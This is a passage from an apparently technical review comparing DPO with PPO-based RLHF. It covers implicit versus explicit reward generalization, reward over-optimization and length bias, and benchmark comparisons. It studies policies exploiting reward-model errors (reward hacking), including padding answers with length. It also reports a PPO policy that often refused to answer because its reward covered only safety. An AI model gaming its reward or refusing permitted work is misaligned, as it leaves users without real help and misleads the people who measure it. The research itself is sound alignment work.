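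This result agrees with the prediction that reward models need less data. It does not test the proposed cause, since Shi and colleagues neither measured whether the reward was sparse nor trained the reward model with a sparse estimator. The experiment also used one small model and compared rewards, not the responses of the resulting policies.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models on Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback, then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

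The reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments on the same dataset, practically a tie, and in more than 90% of those on other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The reward model was also more accurate when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, from those in UltraFeedback to new ones from Llama-3-8B models.

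A difference of a few points in accuracy can matter when a model labels its own training data. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts, labeling the responses with either reward. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Source of labels | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
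| Reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular words. Suppose a model trains on pairs in which "Yes" beats "No", and only the vectors it uses to score tokens can change. A DPO step then changes the vectors for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Sure" and "Never", so it cannot teach the model to prefer "Sure" to "Never". A reward model instead computes its score from a hidden vector that represents the whole text. If "Yes" and "Sure" have similar hidden vectors, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

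With longer responses, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that could have taken its place, including synonyms. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

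The effect is milder on real data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The reward models generally did better than DPO on these and on the original test responses. New responses use different words even when the subject is familiar, so reliance on particular words, rather than the difficulty of writing good summaries, could also explain the held-out results of Swamy and colleagues. It would not explain why Lin and colleagues found that the two methods tied on familiar data. One possible reason is that they tuned the methods separately and gave DPO two passes through the data but the reward model only one.

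The advantage does not seem to come from the reward model's extra layer. Razin and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they had a language model answer whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

The reward model's advantage disappeared when the subject changed. When Razin and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on mathematics and code, implicit rewards ranked answers about as accurately as explicit ones, or more accurately. The same happened when they trained the models on mathematics and tested them on general conversation and code. Lin and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for reward models, possibly because they did not test mathematics or code and their datasets differed in subject and wording at once.

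## Over-optimization of explicit and implicit rewards

The fifth premise of the equivalence argument is that RLHF and DPO both train until they reach their optimum. Real reward models don't match people's preferences exactly, and a policy that keeps raising its score eventually exploits their errors. The score continues to rise while the true quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

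### A gold reward model in place of people

Tracing over-optimization requires judging responses from many stages of training, which is expensive with human labelers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

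They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

- PPO: R(d) = d(a − b log d)
- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the gains fade and then reverse. Each method has its own values of a and b. For PPO, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 above its starting level at a KL divergence of 7.4, then falls back to its starting level at 55. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 and raises the gain to 1.79.

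Gao and colleagues relate the coefficients *a* and *b* to two kinds of error. The first is noise in the proxy's score. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, selecting high-scoring responses raises the true reward by only half as much as the score. Such noise makes *a* smaller than the proxy's score would suggest, but it cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, and therefore *b*, mainly to the second kind of error, which occurs on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Consistent with this, *b* shrank steadily as proxies got larger, while *a* for PPO hardly changed.

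Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by selecting and reweighting samples, not by training policies. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely, though log M fit the smallest proxy about as well. If the formula is right, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

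### The same pattern without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for over-optimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR data, using seven values of β for each loss. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

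With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs that allowed a large divergence did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to decline almost immediately, while the larger models held up better. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and SLiC, and with IPO the largest model showed little or no over-optimization. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves when tested with Gemma2-2B on HH-RLHF.

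Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, with win rate in place of gold reward, had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well as the PPO curve. The experiments are therefore good evidence that win rate peaks and then declines, but not for the PPO formula in particular.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, the DPO policy's win rate against its own reference policy was well below 50% by the second pass, so training had made the model worse.

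### Why removing the reward model is not enough

Reinforcement learning in effect searches for responses that the reward model scores too highly. DPO does not search this way, but its policy is already optimal for its implicit reward, so if that reward is too high for a response outside the data, the policy generates the response too often.

A direct loss can also keep changing the policy after the policy has learned which response people prefer. Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen response's implicit reward is already 2 higher than the rejected one's. Widening the gap to 4 lowers the DPO loss from 0.13 to 0.02. The ranking stays the same, but the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grows by a factor of e^20, or about 500 million. A reward model's gaps can grow too, but its training ends before policy training begins.

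IPO and SLiC also over-optimized, even though IPO has a finite target for the gap and SLiC's loss is zero once the gap reaches a fixed margin, so unlimited gaps cannot be the whole explanation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues emphasize that preference pairs leave most of the policy's probabilities undetermined. They demonstrated this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. Training on a single preference between two paths moved substantial probability to paths outside the data under DPO, IPO and SLiC, and the DPO results varied considerably between runs.

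The usual training statistics are of little use for detecting over-optimization. In the Pythia experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy was closely related to the win rate. The reward model score in RLHF is similarly uninformative, since it rises both before and after actual quality peaks.

### Length as an example

In public preference datasets, chosen responses are slightly longer on average than rejected ones: 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in HH-RLHF, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in TL;DR. Both reinforcement learning and direct preference objectives can greatly amplify this difference.

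In RLHF, the reward model learns to give longer responses higher scores. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers (Stack) and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). They sorted responses into 20-token ranges and measured how much of the increase in reward occurred within each range, where length was nearly constant. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on length. Language models judged the win rates against the fine-tuned model.

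| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The judges may themselves favor long answers, but this doesn't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won nearly as often as the PPO policy, though its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many.

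Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO made a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model write answers about twice as long as those in its training data. Lower values of β led to longer answers. The implicit reward had little correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on the policy's own responses. As with an explicit reward model, the bias was strongest outside the training data.

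They corrected for length by subtracting a penalty c for each token from the reward in the RL objective. Repeating the DPO derivation gives:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + c(|y_w| − |y_l|))]

If c = 0.01 and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer, length accounts for 0.5 units of the reward gap, and the policy has to account only for the rest. On HH-RLHF, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. With the length correction, the win rate rose throughout two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. On TL;DR, the correction shortened summaries but slightly lowered the win rate, though not by a statistically significant amount.

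*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length. It reports that changing how the loss computes likelihoods cut output length by 10–40% and improved performance.

Correcting the reward model was harder in the PPO experiments. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones. The reward model's scores then had almost no correlation with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Much of what it had learned was apparently a preference for long answers.

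Over-optimization remains even when a correction removes the length bias. In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, win rates still rose and then fell when they added Park and colleagues' length correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training toward others. It also reports that a model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Differences of a few points on this benchmark may therefore still reflect length.

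### Early stopping and a larger β

The simplest remedy is to stop training when response quality peaks, but developers first have to find that point. Barla and colleagues showed that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss is not the best one. To choose more reliably, developers must generate responses during training and have people or a separate model judge them, which adds back some of the work that DPO avoids.

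A larger β may do little more than stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward, though they caution that this finding may depend on the training settings. Singhal and colleagues found that a larger β did not reliably control length either. Tripling it cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 120 tokens but barely changed the length of RLCD answers, and the judges preferred standard PPO on both datasets.

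The best β varies widely between experiments. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), one DPO run with Llama-3.3-70B at β = 0.05 produced a model that ended its answers by counting or repeating itself, so the researchers raised β to 0.2. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train Qwen3 models to write stories, and got their best results with the smallest β they tried. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. The recorded KL divergence was still below 1 at that peak, so these policies probably had not moved far enough for a larger β to help.

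A small KL divergence does not always prevent over-optimization, though. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, at a KL divergence below 0.01. The proxy may not have come from human preferences, so the example shows only that a policy can exploit a bad reward at a small KL divergence.

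### Ensembles and pessimistic losses

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that a mistake by one has less influence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors are unbiased and independent, the loss in gold reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so four models would halve it. An ensemble doesn't remove errors that all its models share, and models trained on the same data are likely to share a preference for longer responses.

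The experiments fit this account. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimization in Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles reduced over-optimization but did not prevent several forms of reward hacking.

Barla and colleagues apply the idea to DPO. Their method, PEPO, trains several small adapters on separate parts of the data. It gives each response the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring a per-prompt correction, PEPO gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, favoring the response on which the two policies agree.

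With two or three adapters, PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off instead of falling. The table compares PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised term, each at its best checkpoint. The win rates are against the original model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO therefore does more than avoid the later decline. However, it generates text more slowly because every response requires all the adapters. Adding adapters eventually hurts, since each one trains on less data. Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO avoids the slowdown by changing only the loss. It beat DPO significantly from the second pass onward but had no advantage after the first, so stopping DPO early would have worked about as well in that comparison.

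### More accurate reward models

Larger reward models helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and usually in Raychev and colleagues', even when the reward model was larger than the policy. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicted policy quality less reliably than its size did. Raychev and colleagues also compared language-model judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on human-written stories, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings. Policies lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and final checkpoint with reasoning judges, and 60 with immediate ones.

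The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. But accuracy was misleading even within one training run, where a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The gold judge also has weaknesses. When a different language model compared stories from the best checkpoints, it preferred those from models trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. In one run, the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began 94% of its stories with the same line.

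## Head-to-head results on public preference datasets

Papers on DPO usually compare it with other direct losses, and few also train an RLHF policy on the same preferences. Among the three best-known studies that do, DPO performed better in the one from 2023, and PPO performed better in the two from 2024. The studies differ in how carefully they tuned each method, which reference policy they used and who judged the responses.

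### Sentiment, summaries and dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task whose reward they could measure exactly. GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on movie reviews, had to continue a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores. They varied how far each method could move from the reference policy, using target KL divergences of 3 to 12 for PPO and values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO runs that used the classifier itself as the reward.

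These PPO runs were trained on the true reward, and the policy that maximizes the RL objective has the highest true reward possible at its KL divergence. DPO can therefore have beaten them only because PPO did not reach the optimum. The experiment shows that PPO can be hard to optimize even on a small problem, but it does not show a flaw in the RL objective.

For summarization, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model and were trained on the TL;DR comparisons. When summaries were sampled at temperature 0, so that the model always picked the most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much more stable. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned DPO's β, so DPO might have done better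 with more tuning.

They also asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's directly and collected 272 responses. The result depended on the judge:

| Judge | DPO's summary preferred to PPO's |
|---|---|
| People | 58% |
| GPT-4, asked which summary is better and more concise | 54% |
| GPT-4, asked only which summary is better | 47% |

With the shorter question, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues used the longer one for their main results. With that question, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. When the DPO and PPO policies summarized news articles without further training, their win rates against the human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

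The dialogue experiment on HH-RLHF, often cited as a third win for DPO, includes no working PPO policy. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. The experiment shows that DPO works on dialogue but provides little evidence about PPO.

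### Helpful and harmless dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF with PPO, ordinary DPO and iterative DPO. They scored the outputs with a separate OpenAssistant reward model and used GPT-4 to compare responses to 100 test prompts. They presented each pair to GPT-4 in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie.

| Method | Wins and losses against the fine-tuned model | Wins and losses against the dataset's chosen response | OpenAssistant reward |
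|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58 to 13 | 57 to 22 | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO | 54 to 13 | 55 to 27 | 0.678 |
| DPO | 53 to 16 | 55 to 24 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned model | – | – | 0.532 |

They also compared PPO with each version of DPO directly, with four people judging each pair in the human evaluation:

| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | PPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
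| PPO and DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | People | 38 | 29 | 33 |

PPO does better than DPO in every comparison, but the sample is small. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. The gap in reward scores is clearer, but PPO trains its policy to score highly on a reward model, and a second reward model may share some of the first one's errors. Against the dataset's chosen responses, PPO won only 2 more comparisons out of 100 than DPO. GPT-4 was also told to judge only which response was more helpful, although HH-RLHF covers harmlessness as well.

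Iterative DPO closed 63% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. Like PPO, it used new responses and a reward model, but it kept the DPO loss. This fits the finding that semi-online DPO can match GRPO, and both results suggest that much of PPO's advantage comes from its samples and their labels.

PPO also earned a higher reward than DPO when Xu and colleagues trained on only one of the helpfulness subsets. PPO's reward was 0.602, while DPO's was 0.544, barely above the fine-tuned model's. This would be expected if reward models learn more from limited data, but the subset differs from the full dataset in subject as well as size, so either difference could explain the result.

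### Safety data and the choice of reference policy

PPO's largest lead on preference data comes from an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF with just over 30,000 entries. Xu and colleagues merged the dataset's two kinds of label into one by preferring the more helpful response when both in a pair were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They scored the results using the models released with the dataset.

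They suspected that DPO would perform worse if its reference policy generated responses unlike those in the dataset. The first reference policy was Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data, and the second was the same model fine-tuned further on the safe responses in the preference dataset. They also tried removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then pairs in which both were safe. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

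| Training pairs | DPO, helpfulness | DPO, safe responses | PPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, first reference policy | −4.19 | 55.4% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| All, second reference policy | −1.62 | 71.8% | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe or two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

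With all the pairs, PPO scored much higher than DPO on both safety and helpfulness. Changing the reference policy raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1, and Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is more sensitive to a mismatch between the reference policy and the data. But PPO's safety rate was already near its maximum. On helpfulness, the change improved both methods about equally, by 2.6 points for DPO and 2.8 for PPO.

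The paper's main comparison uses different data for each method, with DPO trained on the twice-filtered pairs (−2.86 and 95.8%) and PPO trained on all the pairs (1.69 and 99.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude from it that PPO's responses are more helpful. When both methods trained on the twice-filtered pairs, DPO did better on both measures. The comparison in the last row may be unfair to PPO, though, because the filtered DPO runs used the second reference policy, while the filtered PPO runs seem to have used the first.

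Xu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for PPO's low helpfulness in that row. After both filters, every pair contains one safe and one unsafe response, so the reward model learns only about safety. Refusing is always safe, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. Here PPO exploited the narrow reward more thoroughly than DPO did.

Iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 99.7% after two rounds, but its helpfulness score stayed near −3. With new samples, DPO therefore matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness.

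### PPO settings

Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier PPO runs partly to implementation, and they identify three important techniques:

- **Advantage normalization** rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- **Large batches** contain 512 responses instead of 64, which makes the gradient less noisy.
- **A moving reference policy** slowly follows the policy in training, as an exponential moving average of its parameters.

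They added the techniques one at a time, using Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems that the model solved with at least one of five programs.

| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% |
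| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

The three techniques turned a large loss into a gain on programming but added only 0.012 on HH-RLHF dialogue. Basic PPO was already well ahead of DPO's 0.611 on dialogue, so the techniques cannot explain PPO's lead there.

The choice of β mattered more there. PPO's reward was 0.718 at β = 0.1 but 0.629 at β = 0.2, while DPO's stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 for β from 0.05 to 0.2. A researcher who tried only β = 0.2 would have found a small difference between the methods.

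The moving reference policy also changes PPO's objective. The KL penalty then mainly limits how quickly the policy changes, so the policy can end up much further from where it started. On dialogue, the moving reference added only 0.002 to the reward, so it hardly affects the comparison with DPO.

### Programming with test cases

The paper's most striking results are on programming, where test cases, rather than preference data, showed whether each program was correct. PPO used the test outcome directly as its reward, with no reward model, while DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs.

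The 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory APPS problems before either method was applied, 44.4% after PPO, and 34.2% after iterative DPO. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Ordinary DPO lowered it to zero, and the model produced many meaningless fragments of code.

These results show that PPO can make good use of an exact reward, but they don't show how well PPO or DPO learns from people's judgments. Semi-online DPO later matched GRPO on mathematics, so DPO does not always fail when a program can check the answer.

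### Five datasets with the same starting model

Ivison and colleagues ran the most carefully matched comparison on preference data. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained on five datasets, one of which, StackExchange, derives its preferences from votes on posted answers. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. For each dataset, they trained DPO and the reward model for PPO on the same labeled pairs, and PPO used the prompts from those pairs. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

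| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead | DPO on the uncut dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 | 57.8 (500,000 pairs) |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 | Not cut |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 | 58.1 (158,530 pairs) |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 | 59.2 (180,099 pairs) |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 | Not cut |

PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of the data. With either method, the best dataset led to a score 6.3 points higher than the worst. Training on Chatbot Arena made the model worse under both methods, mainly because its safety score fell.

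The last column lets us compare PPO's lead with the gain from more data. On all three datasets that Ivison and colleagues had cut, DPO trained on the full set scored higher than PPO trained on the smaller one. Using three to eight times as many pairs therefore raised scores more than switching to PPO did. The study did not include PPO runs on the full datasets, where PPO might have kept its lead. But DPO on the full set may be the better choice for someone with plenty of labeled pairs and little computing power.

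Averaged over the datasets, PPO did better than DPO on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (2.5). Factual knowledge and instruction following hardly differed. Some of these averages depend heavily on one dataset:

- **Safety.** PPO was 12.1 points ahead on Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, the difference was never more than 0.7 points in either direction.
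- **Reasoning.** PPO was 5.4 points ahead on Nectar, and the other differences were no larger than 1.1.
- **Truthfulness.** PPO was 8.0 points behind on Nectar but 2.2 ahead on UltraFeedback.
- **Coding.** PPO was ahead on all five datasets, by 0.5 to 6.6 points.

The methods differ consistently only in coding. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, which may explain their gains in reasoning.

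They repeated the UltraFeedback comparison with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. A sentence in the paper says DPO did better than PPO in this test, but DPO's reported score is lower than both PPO scores.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight methods on Qwen2.5 models within a single code base, so that differences in implementation cannot favor one of them. The task is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the preference pairs come from the models' own answers to the training problems, not from people's judgments. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for the two model sizes on which Li tested reinforcement learning, using a version of GRPO.

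| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% |
| GRPO version | 32.5% | 58.0% |

GRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, many times the variation between random seeds, but slightly lower at 0.5 billion. The 8.9-point lead did not carry over to other tests. Five trained models, including the GRPO and DPO models, scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder set of problems, and within 0.47 points on three general benchmarks.

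The GSM8K scores here partly measured formatting. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the problems right when the scoring program accepted answers in any format, but only 10.7% when it required the expected format. Li concludes that the choice of method matters most on tasks that depend on structured output.

DPO also did worse than plain supervised training at 1.5 billion parameters, so it was a weak baseline. All the methods used the same learning rate, which rules out selective tuning but may suit some methods better than others. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, and DPO used β = 0.1. DPO trained offline, while GRPO used new samples, so the 8.9-point difference reflects both the loss and the samples.

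Li also tested 20 direct losses, including DPO, at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each. None of the others was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons, which supports a similar finding by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

This study is good evidence that an advantage on the training task can disappear elsewhere, but weak evidence about human preferences. Other recent work on preference data mostly leaves out reinforcement learning, as do the main tests of CPO by Yang and colleagues and of AuxDPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

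Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested the reward model's contribution in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026), training Pythia models on HH-RLHF prompts. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO, and they attribute much of the difference to the reward model that labels the new responses. Their method stays offline but trains the policy on the reward model's estimated preference probabilities. It did about as well as iterative DPO with 42% less training time, which suggests that a reward model can help even without new samples.

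Published training recipes show what developers chose. Lambert lists four from the second half of 2025 that used DPO or a close relative:

| Model | Use of DPO |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | On reasoning traces, after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 | Length-normalized, on semi-online data, before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
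| Nemotron 3 | Combined with a second offline loss, on responses scored by a reward model |

LFM2 uses DPO and reinforcement learning as successive stages rather than alternatives. None of these descriptions includes a score for an RLHF policy trained on the same preferences. Lambert, who also worked on the Tülu 2 comparison, thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. This is informed opinion, but developers also choose methods based on cost and experience, so it cannot replace a controlled test.

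### Explaining the differences

The studies controlled for different things:

| Study and data | Policy | Tuning | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, sentiment | GPT-2-large | Several settings for both methods | The true reward | DPO ahead |
| Rafailov and colleagues, TL;DR | GPT-J 6B | β hardly tuned for DPO | GPT-4 and people | DPO ahead by 4 points |
| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | β for both, batch size for DPO, three techniques for PPO | GPT-4, people and a reward model | PPO ahead, 42 to 30 |
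| Xu and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | Batch size for DPO, PPO improved as above | Released scoring models | PPO far ahead on unfiltered data |
| Ivison and colleagues, five datasets | Tülu 2 13B | Pilot search for both methods | 11 benchmarks | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Li, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Same learning rate for all methods | Correct answers | GRPO ahead of DPO by 8.9 points |

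**Tuning effort** probably explains part of the disagreement between the 2023 and 2024 results. PPO fell short of its optimum in the sentiment experiment, and the PPO runs of Xu and colleagues show how much a poor setting can worsen results. They kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation result but trained DPO for a fixed two passes through the data, which may have favored PPO, since DPO policies often get worse with longer training. Ivison and colleagues came closest to tuning both methods equally. In pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO and also searched over PPO's main settings. PPO led by 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 1.2 on UltraFeedback, so better tuning of DPO might still remove the lead on HH-RLHF.

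Reward-model quality had less effect than one might expect when Ivison and colleagues trained PPO policies on UltraFeedback prompts with four different reward models. RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, trained on six datasets | 79.8 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
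| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, trained on six datasets | 73.9 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy. The 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised PPO's average score by 0.6 points, mostly through better mathematics, and widened its lead over DPO from 1.2 points to 1.8. The wider lead is not a fair comparison of the two losses, because only PPO used the 70-billion-parameter model. A fairer test would have used the same model to label new preference pairs for DPO.

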